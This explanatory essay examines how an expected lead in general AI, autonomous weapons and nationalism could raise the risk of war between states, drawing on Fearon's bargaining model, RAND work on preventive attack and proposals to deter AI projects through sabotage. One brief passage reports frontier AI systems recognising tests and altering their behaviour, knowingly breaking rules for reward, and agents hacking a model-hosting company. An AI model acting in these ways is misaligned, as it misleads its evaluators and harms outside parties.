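# How general AI, autonomous weapons and nationalism could combine to cause war between states

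## The claim, and why states fight at all

One claim about AI and war is that rapid progress toward general AI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks), the spread of autonomous weapons (weapons that choose their own targets), widening inequality and nationalism together raise the risk of war between states. This broad claim links domestic politics to more specific concerns about AI. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect advanced AI to reshape the balance of power among nations. Other writers worry about autonomous weapons, or about a rush to build powerful AI before a rival does. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, which lead AI development and both have nuclear weapons.

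### The chain of claims

The claimed chain of cause and effect begins with a state that seems close to general AI. Its rivals expect it to grow much richer and stronger, and they fear what it will do with the advantage. Meanwhile, autonomous weapons make force easier and faster to use, because machines replace soldiers and act before people can deliberate. Inside each country, AI may enrich some people and deprive others of work or standing, and the resulting inequality makes people more receptive to nationalist politicians. Nationalism then makes compromise with other states harder at a time when frightened rivals need it.

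The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* comes fairly close to describing the whole causal chain. It examines how very fast, AI-driven technological change would affect each of the standard reasons for war, and concludes that most would get worse. It counts national pride as a contributing factor, since people who feel unsafe may come to equate acting well with protecting their nation's dignity. But it leaves out inequality and autonomous weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) address autonomous weapons in *Against racing to AGI*. They expect AI development to make these weapons arrive sooner and spread more widely, and the weapons might be able to disable a nuclear rival's command systems or the nuclear weapons themselves.

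Nearly all the evidence is about one link at a time. No past war tests the full combination, so conclusions about it rest on reasoning.

Some specialists doubt the first step in this chain. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that general AI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, in which each side can devastate the other whoever strikes first. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before general AI arrives, when states are most likely to miscalculate. If she is right, faster progress could make war less likely by shortening that period. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls the effect of faster military AI on the probability of great-power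 war "genuinely open", partly because current evidence may suggest that the technology favours defenders over attackers.

### What the terms mean

Definitions of general AI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A looser standard, such as matching an ordinary person, would include much weaker systems, so whether general AI already exists depends largely on the definition. Eddy Keming Chen and co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current AI has human-level intelligence, but this is a minority view. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though estimates have since become much earlier.

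Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Fearon has questioned whether anyone can usefully define something that is assumed to be beyond what anyone can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable.

Coding agents already play a crucial part in building new AI systems, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. Superintelligence remains a theoretical possibility. Today's most advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Some knowingly break rules to get reward. The evidence includes investigations, published in August 2026, into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

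An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Governments have spent years on the exact wording of the definition. The United Nations group of governmental experts on the subject, the GGE on LAWS, worked from a draft that describes a combination of weapons and technological components able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a phrase about scope was still unsettled, and no part of the draft was final until every part was agreed. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed and that states are already developing and using such weapons.

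Nationalism is the belief that one's nation deserves first loyalty and its own state. It often comes with claims of superiority or of grievance against other nations. Some scholars use the word for any politics that puts the nation first, while others reserve it for the belief that one's nation is better than the rest and call plain attachment to a country patriotism. A finding about nationalism in one sense may not hold in the other. Inequality here means the uneven distribution of income and wealth among people within a country. Incomes after tax can be fairly even in a country where a few people own most of the wealth, so findings can depend on which is measured. Voters may also react more to the gaps they perceive than to those statisticians record.

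### How rare war between states is

Most armed conflict today takes place inside countries. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state. Only eight were between states, and in the other 57 a government fought an armed group. Thirteen of the 65 were wars, which UCDP defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. The 193 members of the United Nations form about 18,500 pairs, so roughly one pair in 2,300 was in conflict.

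Eight is still the highest number of conflicts between states since the series began in 1946, and it is up from two in 2023. *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives lower figures, with three such conflicts in 2024 and six in 2025. Both counts doubled in a year. In *Conflict trends*, Rustad (2026) notes that several dormant border disputes have turned violent, and sees the pattern continuing in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran. Conflicts between states can also be very deadly. Russia's war against Ukraine alone caused about 62 per cent of the world's battle-related deaths in 2025.

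PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that published Rustad's paper, attributes the rise to geopolitical rivalry, border disputes and regional escalation, particularly in the Middle East, so the rise should not be read as evidence for the AI claim. The list for 2025 includes India and Pakistan, which shows that states can fight even when both have nuclear weapons. But American and Chinese forces have not fought a war against each other since Korea in the early 1950s, so any estimate of the risk of another has to rely on theory and on comparison with other wars.

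### The bargaining puzzle

Most writers on AI and war start from the theory in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995). The paper starts by observing that war destroys value. Whatever settlement a war finally produces, both sides would have done better to agree to it at the outset and avoid the deaths and expense. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

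In his model, states A and B dispute a stake worth 1, such as a territory they could split at any point. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p and B takes everything with probability 1 − p. War costs A and B cA and cB respectively, so on average fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

A prefers peace whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers peace whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, whenever x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any split between p − cA and p + cB to war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists as long as cA and cB are both greater than zero.

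If two states are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and war costs each of them 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each. A will accept any share above 0.4, and B will accept any split that gives A less than 0.6. The range between them is 0.2 wide, which is the share of the original 1 that war would destroy. If A instead has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 but keeps its width. A stronger state can demand more, but an imbalance of power does not by itself remove the reason to settle.

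The costs of war in this model are relative to how much the states value the territory. If both sides came to value it twice as much while the damage from war stayed the same, each cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and the range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.55. Cheaper weapons also shrink the range, so autonomous weapons and nationalism can have the same effect. Two well-informed states could still find a deal within the narrower range.

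Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be some true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not enjoy the risk of war for its own sake (he allows Hitler as a possible exception). And the states must be able to divide what they are fighting over. He considers none of these assumptions very demanding, so the question is why states with a deal available still fail to reach it.

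### Why bargaining fails

One reason is that states hide things from each other and have a motive to bluff. Suppose again that p = 0.5 and A's cost is 0.1, but A does not know whether B's cost is 0.1 or 0.3. A can demand 0.6, which B will accept either way, or 0.8, which B will accept only if its cost is high. If B refuses, they fight and A gets 0.4 on average. The larger demand is better for A if it thinks the chance of a high-cost B is above 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, for example, demanding 0.8 brings A an average of 0.64, so A can reasonably make that demand despite a 40 per cent chance of war, and a low-cost B can reasonably refuse it.

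A could ask B how badly a war would hurt it. But B gains from claiming to be tough whether or not it is, so A learns nothing from the answer. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. A signal is persuasive only if a bluffer would be reluctant to send it. Leaders can mobilise troops, or make a public threat that would damage their standing at home if they backed down (the damage is known as "audience costs"). Such steps can themselves make war more likely.

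States also conceal strength. Before the war of 1904, Japan had better intelligence than Russia about how the two armies compared, but it could not explain its plan for winning without spoiling the plan. When such secrecy leaves both sides overconfident, there may be no settlement that both prefer to war. AI may make such problems worse. As Rendall and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, and even direct assessments of it are imprecise.

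A deal can also fail when both states have full information, because nobody can enforce it. Fearon compares this commitment problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. States face this problem when attacking first improves the odds of winning. Say A wins with probability 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.35 if B does, with costs still at 0.1. A then needs a share of at least 0.55 to keep the peace, and B will leave it no more than 0.45. No split satisfies both, even though both would prefer a range of splits to war if someone could enforce them. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. He finds no leader reasoning this way even in July 1914, and thinks first-strike advantages mostly aggravate other causes of war by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.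 A state about to grow much stronger has a related problem, because it cannot bind itself to today's terms.

Some stakes may be indivisible. Two princes cannot share a throne, and a dispute over who should sit on the Spanish one led to the Franco-Prussian war. Fearon gives this explanation less weight, because states can add money or other issues to a bargain, or in principle draw lots. He notes, however, that rulers bought, sold and partitioned land far more easily before the age of nationalism. On this view, land is still as divisible as before, but domestic politics stops leaders from dividing it. Powell (2006) treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, because both sides might prefer a fair draw to a war, but the loser of the draw can still fight.

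None of these conditions makes war certain. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin toss came up heads. If so, general AI or nationalism could at most change the odds of war, and the outcome of a single crisis would be weak evidence for or against such an effect.

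Fearon acknowledges that his model leaves out two kinds of misperception that can also cause war. Leaders may believe nationalist rhetoric about the superior courage of their own soldiers, and two military staffs may study the same new technology but reach different conclusions because the problem is too complex for them. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that people under stress, with no comparable situation to learn from, could make large errors while acting in ways that look reasonable.

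Leaders also have interests of their own. A ruler who gets the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm may choose a fight that is bad for the country. In the model, this means replacing the state's cost of war with the leader's. If war would bring A's leader a net private political gain of 0.15, that leader needs a share of at least 0.65 to stay at peace, but B will concede at most 0.6. No peaceful division is then acceptable to both A's leader and B, although the range that both populations would prefer to war is as wide as before. Fearon believes such domestic mechanisms matter a great deal in practice, but he sets them aside to see how far a purely rational account can go. The essay on AI takeoff suggests that AI could weaken one restraint on these leaders if dictators come to hope they can hold power without other people's support.

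### The security dilemma

The security dilemma, which John Herz described in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed in 1978, is another way fear can lead to conflict. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A government might build a powerful AI system to protect its own networks, and a rival that cannot rule out being attacked with it might start building a larger system. Both end up spending more and trusting each other less, even if both wanted only protection. Rendall and colleagues fear that superintelligence could cause an intense security dilemma, because some people believe that whoever builds it first could dominate the world.

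Fearon objects that a spiral of arming does not explain a war on its own. If the first state foresaw that its weapons would provoke an attack, it had every reason to negotiate. If it did not foresee this, something must have kept the rival from making its intentions clear. He accepts that the security dilemma may well foster arms races, but one of the failures of bargaining must also occur for them to lead to war. In the usual account of the dilemma, states distrust each other because they cannot read each other's motives, or because motives may change. Inspections or frank diplomacy could help with the first problem, but a commitment problem can persist even between states that understand each other perfectly.

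## How an expected lead in general AI could lead to preventive war

A state fights a preventive war when it attacks now because it expects a rival to be stronger later. It makes a pre-emptive attack when it believes the rival is about to strike. Writers on AI often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably, but they nearly always mean preventive. A state whose rival is still training an AI system worries about the terms the rival might dictate in a few years, rather than about an imminent attack.

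Suppose that state A is building general AI and state B cannot keep up. The two are evenly matched today and could accept an even division of whatever they dispute. A offers to keep to that division for good, but B cannot rely on the offer because A could get more by threatening war once it is stronger (the commitment problem). B therefore compares a war today with the poorer peace it will have to accept later. Fearon stressed in his 1995 paper that a state in B's position may attack because it expects one-sided bargains later, even if it never expects the other state to attack.

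### Fearon's condition

In Fearon's model of this problem, the two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period, without end. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on. War costs B an amount c, in units of one period's stake. B gives the next period a weight of δ relative to this one, where δ lies between 0 and 1. B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Fearon's condition comes from comparing what B gets on average by fighting now with the most it can get by waiting. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − δ), so fighting now gives B an average of (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. If B waits, A can offer at most the entire stake, 1, in this period. From the next period on, A will leave B only what B could get by fighting then, (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c, which B weights by δ. War is better for B when fighting now gives it more than the 1 and the weighted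 amount added together, and rearranging that inequality gives the condition.

With δ at 0.9, the stake is worth 10 over all time. Let p₁ be 0.5, let p₂ be 0.8 and let war reduce each side's payoff by 2. Fighting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to B. If B waits, a war in the next period would be worth 2 − 2 = 0, so A can demand everything from then on and B will give way. Even if A hands over this period's entire stake, B gets only 1 in total, so it attacks. An even split for ever would be worth 5 to each side, against 3 from a war, but A cannot commit to keeping it.

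At this cost, B does not need to foresee a large shift. It attacks once p₂ passes about 0.58. Nuclear retaliation changes the answer completely. If c is 50, five times the value of everything in dispute, no shift is big enough, because p₂ would have to be above 1. Much lower costs would also keep the peace. Fighting now is worth 5 − c, so once c is above 4, B does better to take whatever A will concede today and give up everything afterwards. (Fearon's formula is exact only while B would still keep something after the shift, so it understates how well high costs deter.)

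In this model, the risk of war depends more on how fast power shifts than on how far. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in ten steps of 0.03. B ends up as weak as after a single jump, but if it applies the condition at each step it never attacks, because A can always concede enough today to make up for B's next small loss. Whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual therefore directly affects the risk of war, and much of the disagreement among specialists stems from this question.

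### A rough test for a single strike

The model treats war as a final settlement between states that both know the odds. A real attack on an AI programme would more likely be a raid or an act of sabotage. It might fail, or merely delay the rival. For such cases a cruder test is easier to use, though it comes from no published model and the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. A strike pays if

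b × q × L > C

Here b is the probability the leader assigns to general AI giving the rival a decisive advantage (a lead large enough for it to impose its will on everyone else), q is the chance that a strike would stop the rival, L is the loss the leader fears from that advantage, and C is the expected loss from the strike itself. If b and q are both 0.4, L is 100 and C is 40, the expected gain from striking is 16, which is less than C, so the leader does not attack.

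Even a leader who is certain of the danger must also think the strike will probably work before it is worth launching. With b at 1 and q still at 0.4, the gain rises to 40, which only equals the loss from striking. The gain exceeds that loss when b = 0.9 and q = 0.8, which raise it to 72.

Between nuclear powers, most of C is the risk of escalation. If a leader sees a 10 per cent chance that the strike ends in a nuclear exchange, and rates that exchange as a loss of 1,000, this risk alone puts C at 100, and no values of b and q can justify a strike to avoid a loss of 100. But if the leader thinks falling under the rival's control would be as bad as a nuclear war, L is also 1,000, and even at the original odds of 0.4 and 0.4 the gain is 160, which exceeds 100. The decision to strike therefore depends heavily on how bad a government thinks the rival's control would be compared with nuclear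 war, which outsiders will find hard to judge.

### When attack is most likely

The most systematic attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025) wrote for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They ask what would follow if progress toward general AI continues, and leave open whether it will. The AI policy writer Jack Clark quotes their four variables from the RAND version of the paper: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its cost, and how inevitable conflict seems.

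The risk of preventive war depends on how large, rapid and lasting leaders expect the shift in power to be. According to a passage reproduced in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an attack is most likely if leaders believe that general AI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first mover's lead will endure. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that has fallen behind may think it has time to catch up, as in the example of ten small steps above.

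How well preventive action works depends partly on how companies build AI. If general AI requires enormous concentrations of computing power, a few data centres may be critical, and an attacker could hope to do lasting damage by hitting them. The RAND paper therefore suggests dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. These measures also make attacking riskier, because a larger operation against more sites is harder to keep limited.

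The last variable is the leader's expectation of having to fight the rival eventually. A leader who expects this does not count all the losses of war against a strike, since waiting would only postpone them and perhaps add to them. Burdette and Demelash include in this variable the expectation that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. Hostility between two governments can therefore make a strike more attractive even when the military facts have not changed.

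After working through three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, though they give no number in their summary. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on general AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions.

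The second conclusion is that the state with the lead may attack first, whereas the usual worry is that the state behind will attack the leader. A state that already has general AI no longer has to guess what the technology can do, and may also be better placed to strike and to defend itself. It could lose its lead, so it can be the declining power in Fearon's model. This argument is plausible, but it is based on scenarios, and no case yet exists to test it.

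Clark points out that the framework also leaves government advisers with an awkward choice, because leaders who take powerful AI seriously are better prepared for it but also the most likely to consider an attack. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what general AI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also deter leaders from taking a great gamble when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is.

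### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect c in Fearon's model to be prohibitively high between the United States and China. A preventive war over AI becomes much easier to explain if leaders expect AI to remove the protection nuclear weapons provide. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this possibility to argue against the view that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and work out their consequences.

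If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage over a rival, it must be able to undermine the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Assuming the rival knows this, it will see a US project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and may attack before the project is finished. It can't rely on deterring the United States afterwards, because a decisive advantage would remove that ability. The assumptions that make racing seem necessary therefore also make racing likely to provoke an attack.

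Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a state that races could avoid a preventive war. Its rivals could be unaware of what is at stake, which contradicts the argument's starting assumption. The state could keep the project secret, which they think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals could believe that they might win the race themselves. This last possibility seems closest to the present situation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, writes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which applying and spreading AI matter as much as building the best model. He also writes that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

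Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that an all-out attack on the United States would be as dangerous to the attacker as superintelligence itself. They think a rival might instead launch a limited strike with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to destroy enough of the project to remove the American lead. Having non-nuclear options could make a rival more likely to strike, since it may expect a milder response.

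In his 2025 chapter for the Perry World House collection, Fearon disputes the assumption that Katzke and Futerman borrow. To escape nuclear vulnerability, a state with general AI would need either to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence, and he considers both unlikely.

A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. Fearon cannot see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success without real tests. The defender can also add decoys, choose routes and hiding places at random, and disconnect its most important systems from outside networks. Cyber attacks on command systems would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to follow them with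 physical destruction or overthrow the government.

Perfect missile defence looks even harder to him, and missiles are not the only way to deliver nuclear weapons. A state that feared losing its deterrent could hide small nuclear devices in its rival's territory, bringing them in the way smugglers bring in drugs. Russia has already reacted to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances on its own.

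If Fearon is right, economic growth from AI would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear state. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its economic output, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and caring more about the outcome can matter as much as having the larger army. He concludes that the military advantage from reaching general AI first is too small to justify a frantic race or an attack.

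His argument has gaps, some of which he acknowledges. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might be a minor worry in that case. AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against today's forces, and states would respond with costly and possibly dangerous efforts to restore their deterrent. The first states to use AI on the battlefield might also seize or hold territory that is not vital to a nuclear rival. Nuclear deterrence does not rule out war over stakes such as Taiwan, where the risk grows the more both sides care about it.

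Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends similar doubts to conventional war. Opponents in war try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes guess wrong. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a successful deception and on French and British generals reacting slowly. An AI might have identified Germany's plan as the best one available, but the plan could still have failed. Opponents also develop counter-measures to new weapons. In Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting, and Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the obvious target for the other. He concludes that the gains from being first would be smaller than people usually assume, and that preventive war should be unlikely as long as leaders share that view.

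Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI will cancel nuclear deterrence, a race to build it invites attack. Fearon argues that AI will not cancel deterrence. Someone could accept both arguments and conclude that a race is either pointless or very dangerous. They differ on what they expect leaders to fear, which is a question about leaders' beliefs.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, also writing in the Perry World House collection, argues that a government could attack a rival it fears is close to being able to launch a disarming first strike with the help of AI, even if such a strike is not technically possible. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that a state in this position may feel it has to strike first.

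In the rough test above, b is what a leader believes. Fearon may be right about submarines and decoys, but his argument won't lower b if the president or general secretary has not read it or does not trust it. The other side of the inequality is harder to misjudge, because a leader who attacks today faces the nuclear weapons the rival already has, and these plainly work. To choose an attack, the leader must believe both that future AI will defeat deterrence and that present deterrence will not apply to a limited strike. A leader could hold both beliefs, but one who fears losing a deterrent has reason to respect the rival's.

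Rendall and colleagues add a reason to think that b is low among government leaders. States have gone to war when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage in power. But policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They do not find this entirely comforting, because the same complacency may lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. A dramatic demonstration of what AI can do might also quickly end the disbelief, and with it the protection against war.

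### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. If a state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The proposal also includes keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands and staying competitive in AI, but the threat of sabotage is central.

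The means of sabotage range from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on the buildings and power supplies it needs. Mazarr explains that the argument covers several dangers. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might overwhelm the others. Terrorists might use it. Its developers might also lose control of it, which would threaten everyone else whatever the developing state intended. A rival therefore has a reason to interfere whether it expects the project to go well or badly for its owners.

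The proposal combines a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast, as Delaney describes it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and so will forcibly stop it with cyber attacks on data centres or physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The recommendation is to make this response predictable enough to deter states from trying. One can accept the forecast and still think governments should try to prevent such attacks altogether.

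In a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticise the idea of threatening to strike a rival's AI projects, and Mazarr has since repeated and extended the paper's objections. He does not find the threat credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, that good intelligence on the rival's progress would be hard to get, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to block the strike, so the threat may encourage it to hurry.

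Mazarr's most serious objection to MAIM is that it could itself cause a war. The threat of mutual destruction kept the Cold War stable because each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead depends on constant readiness to strike first. Each side would watch the other's data centres for signs of an ill-defined danger, and could easily misread them. Mazarr and his co-authors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

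In a reply to critics published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that the prospect of superintelligence gives states a motive for conflict whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say capable states would probably threaten to sabotage projects that seemed to endanger their survival, and that suitable stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This answers the charge that the proposal creates the danger. It does less to show that the threat would work, since a frightened government may still have no target list, no agreed red line and no way of knowing how close its rival is to superintelligence.

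The objection about targets applies more to some kinds of sabotage than others. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would mean hitting hundreds of sites, but ruining one important training run might take only a single successful intrusion or a bribed employee, and the victim might not learn who did it. However, a threat of secret sabotage is a poor deterrent if the other side does not know what will trigger it or whether it has happened. Small attacks would also cause shorter delays. The easier and more deniable form of MAIM is therefore feasible but probably weak, while the form that could stop a superpower's programme is close to an act of war.

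Mazarr also disputes the proposal's assumptions about AI progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Scientific discoveries have to be checked and new weapons have to be manufactured, so even a large intellectual lead might take years to become a material one. If so, there would be no single moment when one state could gain total dominance or when its rivals had their last chance to stop it. In Fearon's model, this corresponds to ten steps rather than one jump. Mazarr admits that leaders might see the matter differently if a sharp threshold appeared. Katzke and Futerman also think that AI would have to advance extremely fast for its first owner to gain a decisive advantage.

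The RAND critics would rather ensure that an attack would achieve little. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to disperse and harden their facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against AI-enabled military forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the rough test, both proposals reduce q. They can backfire if a rival expects the hardening and strikes while the facilities are still exposed.

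### Past decisions about preventive strikes

The closest precedents are cases in which governments attacked a rival's nuclear weapons programme or decided not to. These cases involved a technology that governments expected to shift the balance of power, facilities that an attacker could try to destroy, and uncertain intelligence about the rival's progress.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, this was the situation that most favoured a preventive attack, and some Americans did call for one. The Truman administration rejected the idea, and when the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested in 1950 that the country might have to start a war for the sake of peace, it disowned his speech. Even with a monopoly on the decisive weapon, the United States could not expect an easy war,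 because it had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have responded by advancing into western Europe.

China's programme came closer to provoking an attack. President Kennedy saw a Chinese bomb as a grave danger, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about action to prevent one. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike by the United States alone, though they remained open to action with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

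American intelligence was poor. In August 1964, analysts judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. They also expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant whose progress they had underestimated. A raid on the facility that worried Washington most might have left the source of that uranium intact. The episode supports Mazarr's doubts about thresholds, since planners misjudged both the timing and the right target for something much easier to detect than an algorithm. It also suggests that officials may find an initially frightening shift in power bearable once they work through what the rival could do with it.

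On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Conditions were unusually favourable because the target was one large building above ground, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid, but Iraq did not retaliate militarily. Instead, it pursued nuclear weapons through a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed. Scholars still dispute whether the raid slowed Iraq down or gave it a stronger motive. Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have been more successful, and Syria did not respond with force either.

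Iran had time to learn from these cases and spread its programme over several sites, one of them deep inside a mountain. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites, and the United States then bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended twelve days of fighting. International inspectors then lost track of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. By 2026 the United States and Iran were at war. That war had more than one cause, but the earlier strikes had not settled the conflict over Iran's programme.

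None of the targets of these attacks had nuclear weapons. No state has begun a preventive war to stop the weapons programme of a rival that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities during their border conflict in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, but did not do so. These few cases fit Fearon's model, in which a state does not attack if it expects war to be destructive enough, however large the expected shift in power. They are not evidence of how a government would act if it expected to lose its deterrent altogether, because no government has faced that.

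In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to attack airfields that housed long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. So Katzke and Futerman have some basis for thinking that a limited strike might stay limited. But Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for more than three years, and Russia kept most of its nuclear forces. An American or Chinese attack on the other's leading AI projects would start a conflict between two nuclear powers, and the side under attack might fear that the strike was the first step toward disarming it.

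An AI programme also differs from a reactor in what a strike can destroy. Large data centres are easy to find and take a long time to rebuild, but the trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy and keep elsewhere. Researchers also keep what they know unless the attacker kills them. A strike is therefore more likely to delay the rival than to stop it, so q should be low if the aim is a permanent halt. In a close race, even a few months' delay might seem valuable to a leader who believes that the first state to finish will keep its advantage for good. Leaders would then be most tempted to strike under the assumptions that Fearon, Weisiger and Mazarr think are least likely to be true.

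## How an AI arms race works, and whether arms races lead to war

Companies, governments and armed forces compete for different things in what people call the AI race. Companies want customers, investors and skilled staff. Governments may want general AI before a rival state has it. Armed forces want AI weapons at least as good as their opponents'. Only the military contest is an arms race in the usual sense, in which states build up military power in response to each other. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in an article cited in the Perry World House collection, count five races between the United States and China alone.

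The commercial race is the easiest to observe. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, which he said was necessary to win. But several firms can sell similar products and all make money. *Against racing to AGI* defines a state as racing for general AI if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to get general AI sooner than anyone else. Such a race has a finishing line, whereas military competition can go on indefinitely. The American Replicator programme, announced in 2023, was part of the military competition. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers.

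These races affect one another, because companies build the models that governments and armed forces use. They are also easy to confuse from abroad. When American firms spend heavily to beat each other, Chinese leaders may think the United States is mobilising against China.

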